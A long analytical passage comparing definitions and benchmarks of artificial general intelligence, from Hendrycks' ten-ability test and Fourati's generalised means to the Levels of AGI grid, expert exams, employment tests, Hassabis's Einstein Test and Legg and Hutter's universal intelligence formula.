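Common sense is one of five parts of general knowledge in the test. It counts for 2% of the total score, and GPT-4 received the full 2%. The sample questions include what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete, what people do at an airport before they board, and whether a sandwich takes longer to make than a loaf of bread. To pass, a machine must score above 85% on PIQA, a benchmark about handling everyday objects, and above 80% on a set of simple moral judgements.

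If common sense is a body of facts that adults share, then a machine that scored 27% overall already had it in 2023. Few defenders of the everyday standard would accept that, because questions about these facts don't test whether a machine can recognize when they are relevant. An adult carrying shopping across a stone floor has to remember, without being asked, that a bottle in the bag could break.

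Most things adults find easy come under other headings. Working out what another person knows counts for 2%. Planning and noticing that the rules of a game have changed without warning count for 1% each. Saying where the stove would be if you stood at the fridge facing the window comes under working memory. Spotting that a video shows something physically impossible is part of vision, and keeping up a conversation without long pauses is part of hearing. Remembering a friend's news or a shopping list belongs to memory storage. Social skill has no heading of its own. Empathy comes under common sense, reading faces under vision, and guessing what others believe under reasoning.

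GPT-5 lost 43 points, only one of them for general knowledge. It lost the other 42 on things like remembering last week, finding a route through a maze and reacting quickly, most of which adults do without having studied them. So the test measures a good deal of everyday competence, even though the line labelled "commonsense" measures very little of it. However, some of those points have no obvious connection with the everyday standard, since a person can be slow with a mouse without lacking common sense.

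### Averages and weak points

Because the total is a plain sum, a machine that failed every common-sense question could still score 98%. That is unlikely in practice, since other parts of the test also depend on common sense. In one reading question, a trophy will not fit in a suitcase "because it was too large", and the reader has to work out whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase.

Memory is a more realistic example. A machine that stored no new memories but did everything else perfectly would score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues raise this example themselves, say that such a machine would have a form of amnesia, and recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. It would not be an AGI under their definition, which requires a score of 100% and therefore passing everything. The average matters for claims about how close a machine has come to AGI.

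Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that an average gives a misleading answer even to that question, because it lets strength in one ability pay for the lack of another. He replaces it with a family of averages called generalised means. For *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the formula is

M(*p*) = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

The number *p* controls how far a high score can make up for a low one. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean. As *p* falls further, the result approaches the lowest score. With two scores of 90% and 10%, these four rules give 50%, 30%, 18% and 10%. Fourati averages M(*p*) from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1 to avoid choosing a single value.

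He applied this to the two models' published scores. His starting total for GPT-5 was 58%, one percentage point higher than in the current version of the original paper.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (*p* = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| *p* = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over all *p* from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

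GPT-5's zero for storing memories accounts for most of the difference between its ordinary average of 58% and its score of 24% by Fourati's formula. Fourati also considers an imaginary successor that scores 30% on that ability and is otherwise the same. Its ordinary average would be only three points higher, but its score by his formula would more than double, to roughly 55%.

That sensitivity is the purpose of the method, but some of it comes from a technical choice. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero whatever the other scores were, so the calculation replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth of full marks, which is finer than anyone can measure memory. With a floor of 1% of full marks, GPT-5's geometric mean rises from 16% to about 39%, and its overall score from 24% to about 36%. GPT-5 still appears less general than its average suggests, but the exact figure does not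 mean much.

The new rule lowers the score of the machine with no memory from 90% to about 38%. It barely changes the score of the machine with no common sense, which still gets about 98%, because common sense is only one-fifth of general knowledge and the machine's lowest score on any ability is therefore 80%. To lower that machine's overall score substantially, a strict rule would have to apply inside each ability as well. For example, if the geometric mean combined the five parts of general knowledge, the machine's score for that ability would drop to 6%, and its overall score to about 72%.

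Fourati applies the geometric mean within each of the ten abilities, weighting each part as the test does. GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70% to 19%, and its hearing score from 60% to almost zero. It transcribed speech as well as people do, even over background noise, but failed the small tests of rhythm, musical judgement and telling speech sounds apart. By the same rule, someone with otherwise perfect hearing who can't keep a beat would score only 25% for hearing. A weakness should lower the total only as far as other abilities depend on it. Much of adult life depends on memory and very little on rhythm, but neither the plain average nor the stricter rules account for this.

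Fourati supports his measure by arguing that human abilities rise and fall together, and that the weakest part of a complex system often limits the whole. The first point is about people and does not show that a machine needs the same balance. He also notes that GPT-5's 24% is close to the 10% to 18% that versions of it scored on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles. The two numbers measure different things, so their closeness may well be chance. His second example also suggests this, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 67% on his measure across 17 benchmarks but 31% on the same puzzles.

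### How educated is "well-educated"?

Many ordinary adults would do badly on parts of this test. Mathematics includes competition-level algebra and geometry, university probability, and multivariable calculus. History includes the causes of the Thirty Years' War and how Greek sculptors posed their figures. For science, social science and history, the test uses the American exams that ambitious school pupils take for university credit. It requires the top grade, which roughly a fifth of candidates reach, though two subjects in each group are enough for full marks. Mathematics and these school subjects together make up 16% of the total score, eight times as much as common sense.

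Other parts of the test also set a high bar. Full marks for Raven's matrices require a score at the 90th percentile, which about nine in ten people would miss. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the test, rather than just anyone with a college degree. Hardly anyone has mastered all of calculus, art history, mental rotation and musical judgement, so nearly every well-educated adult would fall short of the standard named after them. They could fix this by setting the pass mark at what well-educated adults score, but nobody has published that figure.

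Scores on the test also depend on a particular kind of education. The questions are in English, and its authors admit that some favour Americans. For one question, test-takers have to name the US president. For another, they hear the opening of "White Christmas" and have to give the next word. The herbal knowledge that Sternberg found among Kenyan children would score no points.

Even so, the test is far from the expert standard. It does not require a machine to treat a patient, draft a contract or audit a bank. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are measuring "human-level AI", meaning the abilities that well-educated individuals often have, and not "economy-level AI". The latter would combine the knowledge and skills of all such people, which is far more than any individual has. They deliberately leave out jobs because specialised know-how is separate from the general abilities they want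 to measure, and because a high score would not predict how fast machines take over work.

The paper also rejects profit as a sign of general intelligence. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once treated AGI as a system able to earn $100 billion, but the iPhone has earned billions and is not intelligent. The paper uses a separate name, "Replacement AI", for machines that do almost every task, including physical work, better and more cheaply than people. Other systems it lists, such as one that could engineer a pandemic, might arrive before or after AGI. A machine with a low score could therefore still be dangerous or change the economy.

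### Legg's grades of AGI

Shane Legg, who proposed the term "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel, sets a lower standard. He now uses the term "minimal AGI" for an agent that can at least do "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically ...", as he put it in a December 2025 interview on Google DeepMind: The Podcast. He had described AGI in similar terms on the Dwarkesh Podcast, adding that it could possibly do more.

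Calculus and knowledge of the Congress of Vienna fail that test because most people lack them, while remembering yesterday's conversation passes. Legg's wording also includes a combination rule. A machine that can't do something people typically can does not qualify, however good it is at other things. GPT-5, as Hendrycks' group tested it, would fail on memory alone.

Legg places "full AGI" above minimal AGI, and superintelligence above both. Full AGI covers everything human minds have achieved, including new scientific theories and symphonies. He expects it three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*.

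The grades let both sides of the dispute use the term "AGI" with different adjectives. Minimal AGI is close to the everyday standard without the physical tasks. Full AGI requires more than the expert standard, because most experts never produce a new theory. But the grades are ordered as if a machine will learn the ordinary things first. A system that proved new theorems but couldn't remember its users from one day to the next would have part of full AGI without having reached minimal AGI, and the scale has no grade for such a system.

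### Google DeepMind's cognitive profile

Legg and other researchers at Google DeepMind also proposed a way to measure such mixtures. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) divides the mind into ten faculties, based more on psychology and neuroscience in general than on IQ tests. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what you know and keeping track of your own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

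Common sense is again a small item, listed under memory beside specialist knowledge of subjects such as law and medicine. But the wider list includes some abilities that questions about bottles and concrete don't test. Attention includes noticing an unexpected change while busy with something else, such as the smell of smoke from the kitchen. Memory includes remembering, without a reminder, to buy milk on reaching the shop. Social cognition has its own heading.

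Evaluators first test the machine on a wide range of tasks that it has not seen before. They give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large and representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Then they report the percentage of those adults the machine beats in each of ten faculties, without combining the results into a total. Burnell and colleagues chose this sample because real situations call for knowledge that people usually finish acquiring only as adults, often through schooling. The sample is much closer to the ordinary adult than a person with top grades in physics and history is, and closer than the skilled adults with whom Google DeepMind compared machines in its 2023 "Levels of AGI".

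Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles but do not say which would amount to AGI. A machine below the median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real tasks. A machine above the median on all ten would probably do well in many settings. One at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample at anything tested.

Few adults are above the median on all ten scores. If the scores were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be. Human abilities tend to go together, but even if every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.5, the figure would be about one in eleven (assuming the scores are normally distributed). An everyday standard that requires the median on every faculty therefore sets a level for machines that most adults don't reach. A lower bar on each faculty, such as the level that nine adults in ten reach, would be closer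 to what people mean when they say that an ordinary adult can cope.

### Objections to giving machines human tests

Psychologists can give people a short test because the results predict how they will do at other tasks. Someone who does well on Raven's matrices will probably learn a new job quickly, though the test contains nothing about the job. A machine may solve the matrices and still be unable to learn anything. Hendrycks and colleagues concede this, and treat each score as a measure of the tested ability alone. That weakens their definition, which includes versatility. If a test result predicts nothing beyond itself, a machine that scores 100% has shown only that it can do what is on the list. Todd similarly suspects that even 100% would not be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to turn into a benchmark.

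A machine may also have seen the questions, or very similar ones, during training. The usual defences are to keep questions secret, reword them, and have outsiders check the results. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a good score on a particular dataset usually doesn't prove that a machine has the ability, so graders should try fresh examples too. These defences work reasonably well against memorised answers, but they make the score depend on the grader's judgement.

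Tools also complicate the comparison with adults. A reader of Todd's essay objects to every definition based on human ability, because ability varies enormously with the time and equipment allowed. A mathematician does far better with a pencil than without one, and better still with mathematical software. Burnell and colleagues would test a machine together with its built-in tools and give the human sample the same tools. That makes the comparison fair, but it can change what the test measures. For example, a history quiz no longer tests memory if both sides can search the internet. Burnell and colleagues recommend deciding which tools to allow test by test. That seems right, but it means that any claim that a machine is "better than most adults" will always need to specify which tools the adults had.

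Comparing machines with human adults can produce strange results for speed. Hendrycks' group gives speed 10% of the total score and penalizes machines for time spent thinking, so GPT-5 lost marks for reacting slowly to simple signals. GPT-5 could also read far faster than any person, but this earned it only 1%, the same as it would have got for matching an average educated adult. Reaction time matters a great deal in a self-driving car but hardly at all in a machine that answers letters. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware, and they recommend reporting it separately.

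Burnell and colleagues say their tasks measure what a system can do, whatever mechanism it uses. This is their answer to critics who would say that human tests penalise a mind for being built differently. For instance, the distinction between short-term and long-term memory describes the brain and may not fit a computer, so they ask only how much a system can remember, for how long and how accurately. They accept that machines already have abilities with no human counterpart, such as sensing distance with lasers. Their list leaves these out, which does no harm when the question is whether a machine matches an adult.

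The opposite and more serious problem is that tests designed for people can miss weaknesses that people do not have. Examiners rarely ask an adult to solve the same problem twice, because an adult who solved it once would almost certainly solve it again. But a language model may give a very different answer when it repeats a task, particularly a long one. Evaluators can deal with this by repeating each task many times and reporting the spread of results, as Burnell and colleagues advise. They can also adapt their tests to any other weakness they have thought of.

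The test also needs a better human baseline. Hendrycks' group takes its pass marks from many sources, including exam grades, published human scores on particular benchmarks, and round numbers such as 80%, so the total is not based on any single group of adults. Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier efforts for lacking robust human comparisons, but their own method needs tests that did not exist when they proposed it. The largest gaps were in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, which include much of the everyday standard. In March 2026, Burnell and Kelly's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a public contest to build the missing tests on Kaggle, a data-science competition website.

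## Standards based on expert fields

Many tests of expertise already exist, because universities, professions and employers have been setting them for centuries. Definitions of AGI based on skilled work still differ widely on whose performance a machine must match, in how many fields, and how well.

### Matching elite scientists

*Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 2003) proposes comparing machines with some of the most accomplished people alive. Edward Feigenbaum had pioneered expert systems, programs like MYCIN that apply a large store of specialist knowledge to problems in a single field. He wanted an alternative to the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which.

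In his version, the organisers pick three fields of science, engineering or medicine, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each field, the human player and the judge are both members of the US National Academies, which elect leading researchers. The judge sets problems, asks for explanations and discusses theories, as one might with a colleague. The organisers may limit the conversation to the field's jargon, so the machine does not need a full command of ordinary language. The machine passes if at least one of the three judges cannot reliably tell it from the human.

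The test sets a very high standard in a very narrow field, so a machine could pass by matching a top molecular biologist while knowing no astrophysics. Feigenbaum did not offer it as a definition of general intelligence. He called expert systems "partially intelligent" and thought researchers should study the parts of intelligence more or less separately. In his view, the Turing test mostly examines breadth, which requires a vast store of everyday knowledge like Cyc's. After decades of building expert programs, he considered depth of reasoning a more manageable target, and he expected that matching a leading scientist talking about science would be easier than matching an ordinary person talking about anything.

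Feigenbaum also noted that a machine far better than the scientists could fail his test. It would offer solutions and theories that no human had reached, which would make it easy to spot.

### Doing people's jobs

In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which a machine passes if it can do the jobs that people ordinarily do. The test covers paid work and compares the machine with whoever holds each job, and the machine must be good enough to do that job. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes his proposal to measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013), Nilsson required only that machines be able to do the jobs, whether or not employers use them, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear, as making buggy whips did.

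Nilsson's version of the expert standard includes the ability to learn. He called for "general-purpose, educable systems" that can learn any of the thousands of jobs humans do, rather than a separate program for each job, although such programs could in principle do most paid work between them. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes his call and adopts it as a practical goal for AGI research.

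OpenAI's charter sets a higher level, because the machine has to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". It must also be "highly autonomous", which rules out a program that needs a supervisor at every step. The charter doesn't specify whether "most" refers to the number of jobs, hours worked or money earned. It also doesn't specify which humans the machine must outperform, though the sensible reading is the people who do each job for a living.

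OpenAI has kept this definition since 2018, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, now emphasizes it less. In a 2024 interview quoted by Scientific American, he said he no longer thought of AGI as a single moment. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles he published that year deal increasingly with the present.

### Percentiles of skilled adults

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes a grid meant to accommodate most of these definitions. The rows are levels of performance. The two columns separate narrow systems, which do one clearly defined task or set of tasks, from general ones, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills. The version below omits the bottom row, which is for things that are not AI, such as a calculator.

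| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None |
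| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

"Skilled adults" are the people who have the skill in question. To be Competent at writing English, for instance, a machine must do at least as well as the median adult who is literate and fluent in English. This definition works less well for skills that come in degrees. The median tournament chess player is much stronger than the median person who knows the rules, so the same program could be Expert compared with people who know the rules and below Competent compared with tournament players. Morris and colleagues run into this difficulty when they rate DALL-E 2, an early image generator, as Expert because it made better pictures than most people can draw. That rating compares it with the public, not with illustrators.

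A general system's rating depends on its performance on "most" cognitive tasks, so neither the everyday standard nor the expert standard matches a single rating. A machine with exactly the abilities of an ordinary adult would be Competent at everyday tasks, because nearly all adults have those skills, but no better than an unskilled person at law or medicine. On a list of 100 tasks, it would count as Competent AGI if 70 were everyday tasks, but only as Emerging AGI, along with the ChatGPT of 2023, if 70 came from the professions. A machine that beats nine specialists in ten in every profession but cannot cope with daily life would be Expert AGI on the mostly professional list and below Competent on the mostly everyday one.

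The Competent AGI cell thus fits the everyday standard if most tasks on the list are everyday ones. It also fits the expert standard if matching the median practitioner is enough, but if the machine has to master each field, the right cell is Expert AGI. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI is probably the best match for many existing definitions, including Legg's "minimal AGI," which requires a machine to do what people can typically do. They place OpenAI's definition two rows higher, at Exceptional. That seems too high, because a machine that did better than 60% of the workers in most jobs would already outperform the typical worker.

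The paper also describes a stricter way to use the grid. To show that a system is *not* an AGI at some level, a tester only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Morris and colleagues expect the share of tasks a system must pass to be very high, though probably below 100%, because people's abilities are uneven too. Under this rule, a system that performs like a brilliant lawyer but cannot cope with daily life would fail. This check is close to the everyday standard, even though the grid looks like an expert one.

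The grid has only two settings for breadth. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) replaces them with five levels of generality.

### Exams and work tests

Morris and colleagues did not propose a benchmark, so supporters of the expert standard usually point to tests built by other groups. Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI launched in January 2025, has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. More than 1,000 specialists contributed questions, each with a definite answer that can't be found with a quick internet search. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) gives examples, such as naming Jason's maternal great-grandfather in Greek mythology and working out how the forces on a block are related as it slides along a rail on the end of a rigid rod.

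The organisers tested every submission on leading models and rejected any question that the models answered correctly. Around 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempted submissions passed this test, and reviewers chose the final set from these. This selection partly explains the low scores at launch, when OpenAI's o1 scored highest with 8.3%. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 48.4% by February 2026. GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model whose release prompted the announcements of AGI in September 2026, scored 57.2% with tools, according to the AGI Society.

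Human experts score about 90% in their own subjects, so Astra was well behind them. But someone who knew only one subject in a hundred, and knew it perfectly, would get about 1% on the whole exam, and no individual is likely to come near Astra's total. A high score would show expert performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but the exam's authors accept that it would not by itself show AGI or the ability to do independent research.

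FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, consists of original mathematical problems whose answers a program can verify. The hardest set, Tier 4, is at the level of research mathematics. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, so the set is close to saturation and is no longer much use for comparing strong models.

The same model did much worse on practical tasks that it had to complete as an agent over many steps. OpenAI reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which involves operating ordinary computer programs, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which involves technical jobs at a command line. On Agents' Last Exam and AutomationBench, which give agents professional work, Astra scored 59.3% and 41.4%. These percentages don't measure how well a human worker would do, so they cannot place Astra on a grid of percentiles. They do show that a model that solves nearly all of a set of research-level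 mathematics problems can still fail more than half the tasks in a test of automation.

*How to test for artificial general intelligence* proposes a "Turing-AGI Test", which is closer to Nilsson's proposal and compares the machine directly with a worker. The candidate, either a machine or a skilled professional, uses a computer with a web browser, video calls and other software. A judge designs several days of work, such as training as a call centre operator and then taking calls, with feedback along the way. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person. Memorised answers are of little use because the judge can choose a job that the machine's makers did not expect. But a few days of one job is a small sample, and the result would depend heavily on which job the judge chose.

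### Rediscovering general relativity

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test, which he calls the Einstein Test. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) explains that researchers would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could independently derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Business Chief's *DeepMind CEO* reports that Hassabis considered this a good test for AGI and said that today's systems "clearly would not be capable" of passing it.

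The test compares a system with one man on one problem in physics. It requires work at a level among the highest any scientist has reached, so nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed it.

Several teams have already tried versions of the idea, according to Zhang Jiaxin's Chinese article *Can AI Achieve “Einstein-Style” Scientific Breakthroughs?* (2026), which draws on a report in *Nature*. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on texts from before 1900 and gave it evidence that physicists of the time could have observed, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it the thought experiment about a person in a lift that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it could not develop the thought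 and mostly imitated the style of old physics books.

Nick Levine and colleagues set their model's cut-off at 1930, but it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s because some of the old documents carried wrong dates or had later material mixed in. A leak like that could let a system pass the test without discovering anything. A failure would also be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models learn from, so a system might fail just because it had too little training text.

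The test isolates an ability that most exams do not test. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a known rule to a case, induction infers a rule from many cases, and abduction proposes a new explanation. Zahavy argues that Einstein needed abduction to reach his starting assumptions because he had few observations to generalise from. Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly work out the consequences of those assumptions but is "structurally incapable" of coming up with them.

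Zhang reports evidence on both sides. In July 2026 the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues tested a model of orbits on several simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system. But two months earlier an AI had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Mullainathan called that a real conceptual advance because the AI had introduced some small new abstractions. The AI was still combining ideas from the existing literature, so it did not make a leap like Einstein's. Even so, the result makes "structurally incapable" look too strong, because the AI's advance may differ from Einstein's only in degree.

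A system that clearly passed Hassabis's test might still not be general. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and developing general relativity requires only some of them. Feigenbaum imagined a machine that could create physical theories as well as Einstein but was very poor at handling ordinary language. Such a machine could pass the test without meeting Hassabis's definition of AGI, and Feigenbaum wrote that it would be only partially intelligent by Turing's criterion.

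### Why expertise might be the right test

The best argument for the expert standard is that general intelligence makes expertise possible. Evolution gave people eyes, hands and a feeling for one another's moods, and other animals also find food, raise young and cope with surprises. But evolution didn't prepare anyone for tax law or quantum mechanics. People can master such subjects only because their intelligence extends well beyond the problems that shaped it, which seems to be what "general" means.

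In people, expertise is good evidence of general intelligence, since a barrister had to learn the law with the same mind she uses for everything else. A machine may have acquired its expertise differently. Feigenbaum concluded from his work on expert systems that specialist knowledge matters far more than powerful reasoning. In a medical emergency, he would have wanted his colleagues to take him to Stanford's medical school rather than its mathematics department, even though some of the world's best reasoners worked in mathematics. Engineers built tens of thousands of expert systems, some of them world-class at their tasks, but none was generally intelligent.

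Requiring many fields instead of one helps, but perhaps not enough. MIRI describes a "Kludge AI" that bundles the best narrow programs into one system. With enough programs, it could pass a long list of professional exams and still fail at a job that was not on the list. Adams and colleagues make a similar complaint about Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. They say engineers would have had to reprogram much of it for use in insurance, and they compare this to performing brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task. The argument from expertise therefore works best for tests that include a period of training, like Nilsson's and the Turing-AGI Test, and less well for written exams.

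Hard tasks can also distinguish between systems that perform equally well on easy ones. If every model gets full marks on a test, the test can't show which is more capable, and Humanity's Last Exam left plenty of room for improvement when it appeared. This is a good reason to keep writing harder tests, but a weaker reason to define AGI by tasks that are hard for people, because, as Moravec observed, some of those tasks are easy for machines. MIRI ranked four tests in what seemed to be increasing order of difficulty: the Turing test, making coffee in a strange house, earning a university degree as a student, and passing the employment test. That ranking reflects what people find hard. Astra's results show that what people find hard can be a poor guide to what a machine finds hard, since few people would expect someone who excels at research mathematics to struggle with routine automation.

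A machine's effects on work and science depend on its expertise. One that could do the work of engineers and scientists would change the world more than one with only the common sense of an ordinary adult. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that during ten days in November 2026, AI systems helped to prove the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers, separate major classes of algebraic problems by complexity, and produce a candidate theory of quantum gravity. People still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. Morris and colleagues expect widespread job losses to become likely at the Expert AGI level, as machines become good enough to replace workers in one industry after another.

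These effects matter more to most people than whether a machine can follow a dinner-party conversation, but they don't require generality. AlphaFold changed biology even though it can do only one thing, and a system could prove the Riemann hypothesis without knowing how to draft a contract. Some results also come from more than one system. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, which an internal model had generated and Astra had then formalised and verified. As the AGI Society points out, what several AI systems have done together does not show what any one of them can do. The effects strongly justify tracking expert performance closely, but they are a poor reason to call it general intelligence.

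### A standard for a whole society

No person has mastered every field. If it takes ten years to become good at a profession, a person can learn four or five in a working life. MIRI, which leaned towards the employment test, suggested giving machines a vocational exam for each important job, but conceded that this was a bit unfair because probably no single human could pass a long list of them. Such a test compares one machine with a whole workforce. Feigenbaum's test covers only three fields, but it also compares the machine with a different scientist in each.

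MIRI defends the expert standard by arguing that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all the exams if they had a whole lifetime to train for each, and that a machine with near-perfect memory and no need for sleep could train much faster. This is a fair prediction about many machines, but it implies that a machine exactly as intelligent as a person, learning at a person's pace, would fail. The standard therefore requires unusual speed or memory as well as general intelligence. Passing it would be strong evidence of general intelligence if the machine were also proven able to learn unfamiliar jobs, but failing it would be very little evidence that a machine lacks general intelligence.

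### Prices and unpaid work

A further problem with OpenAI's definition is that the economic value of work changes with prices. Suppose a country's paid work is worth $100 billion a year, with $60 billion from desk work and $40 billion from manual work. A machine that outperforms people at all the desk work and none of the manual work meets the definition, because it covers 60% of the value. Employers start using it, and competition cuts the price of desk work by 80%. Customers buy the same amount as before, but desk work is now worth $12 billion out of $52 billion, or 23%. The machine no longer meets the definition, although it is as capable as before.

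Fixing the list of jobs and their pay at a certain date would solve this, and a strict application of the charter's definition should probably use 2018, the year OpenAI published it. But the list would slowly go out of date, and it would still leave out anything people do without pay. Cooking and childcare would count as paid work but not when done for one's own family. Morris and colleagues add that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no well-defined economic value, though they may count indirectly, through the sale of novels or the success of a good manager.

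### Jobs full of everyday judgement

Much paid work requires little special training. In lecture slides titled *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nilsson (2008) takes 22 jobs from a US government list of more than 1,500 and asks whether machines could do them. They include financial examiner, computer programmer, paralegal and geographer, but also dishwasher, receptionist, housekeeping cleaner, security guard, home health aide and roofer's helper. Only about a third of the 22 would usually require a degree or long formal training. The rest depend mainly on abilities that employers expect any adult to have, such as noticing that a visitor is lost or that an elderly client has not eaten.

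Professional work also depends on everyday abilities. David Dorsey, writing for the OECD, notes that the US Social Security Administration considers activities such as shopping for groceries, dressing and getting to work when it decides whether a disabled person can hold a job. Vocational exams seldom test such abilities because, as Ernest Davis points out in another OECD text, people who design tests for humans take them for granted. Passing such an exam therefore does not show that a machine has these abilities.

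The employment test includes much of the everyday standard, although it looks like an expert one. The Foresight Institute treats the coffee test as a special case of it, and home helps do have to make coffee in unfamiliar kitchens. How much the two standards overlap depends on which jobs are in the test. If it covers all paid work, a machine has to be able to clean an unfamiliar kitchen and calm an angry customer. If it covers only work done at a computer, it excludes dishwashers and roofers' helpers but still includes paralegals and financial examiners, so a machine can pass with much less of what an ordinary adult can do.

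## Measuring breadth separately from skill level

Some researchers have tried to define generality without a list of jobs or everyday tasks, so that they don't have to choose between everyday competence and expert skill. Most of them also distinguish the range of tasks a system can do from how well it does them.

### Every environment a computer could simulate

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared dozens of definitions of intelligence, most of them by psychologists, and looked for what they had in common. They concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They wanted a measure that would work for a dog, a fly or a chatbot as well as for a person, so it could not assume language, hands or a human comparison group. An IQ score would not do either, because it only ranks someone within a population. Their formula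 is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, which can be anything that receives signals and chooses actions |
| μ | An environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward |
| E | All environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment |
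| K(μ) | The length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit |
| Υ(π) | The agent's "universal intelligence" |

One of their sample environments has two actions, up and down, and rewards the agent whenever it does the opposite of what it did last time. The agent isn't told this rule, and the reward halves each round, so an agent that spots the pattern early collects much more than one that spots it late. The formula therefore gives credit for learning as well as for skill.

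Suppose there were only three environments, with descriptions of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. An all-rounder that collects 90% of the reward in the two simple environments and nothing in the third scores about 0.14. A specialist that collects all the reward in the third and nothing in the others scores about 0.001. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter expect Deep Blue to score very low. They argue that it would score lower than a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

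The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best one. Nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58, but that answer would be marked wrong on an IQ test. Legg and Hutter infer that an intelligent agent prefers simple explanations, and that a measure of intelligence should reward it for doing so. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their emphasis on performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection has some force, because preferring simple explanations may be a good habit of thought even if simple environments are not the ones that matter most.

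The weighting favours neither everyday nor expert tasks as people know them. A program that simulated a stranger's kitchen would need to include the layout of the room, the behaviour of liquids and hinges, and an owner who might walk in. A program for a hospital ward would need at least as much detail. If the kitchen took a million bits, its weight would be a decimal point followed by about 300,000 zeros, and nobody could detect its effect on an agent's score. Chess has short rules, so it gets far more weight than a kitchen or a ward, but still almost none compared with the game of up and down. An adult's knowledge of the world, whether of cups or of contract law, is useless in nearly all the environments that determine the score. Legg and Hutter wonder whether humans would do much better than some machine learning algorithms, since so much of the brain is specialised for the human senses.

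The formula does not quite remove the need to choose, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be large. A language with a built-in command for "kitchen" would make kitchens a simple environment, and agents that cope with kitchens would move up the ranking. Legg and Hutter admit that the order of agents can change this way. They expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the language is simple, but they know of no elegant solution.

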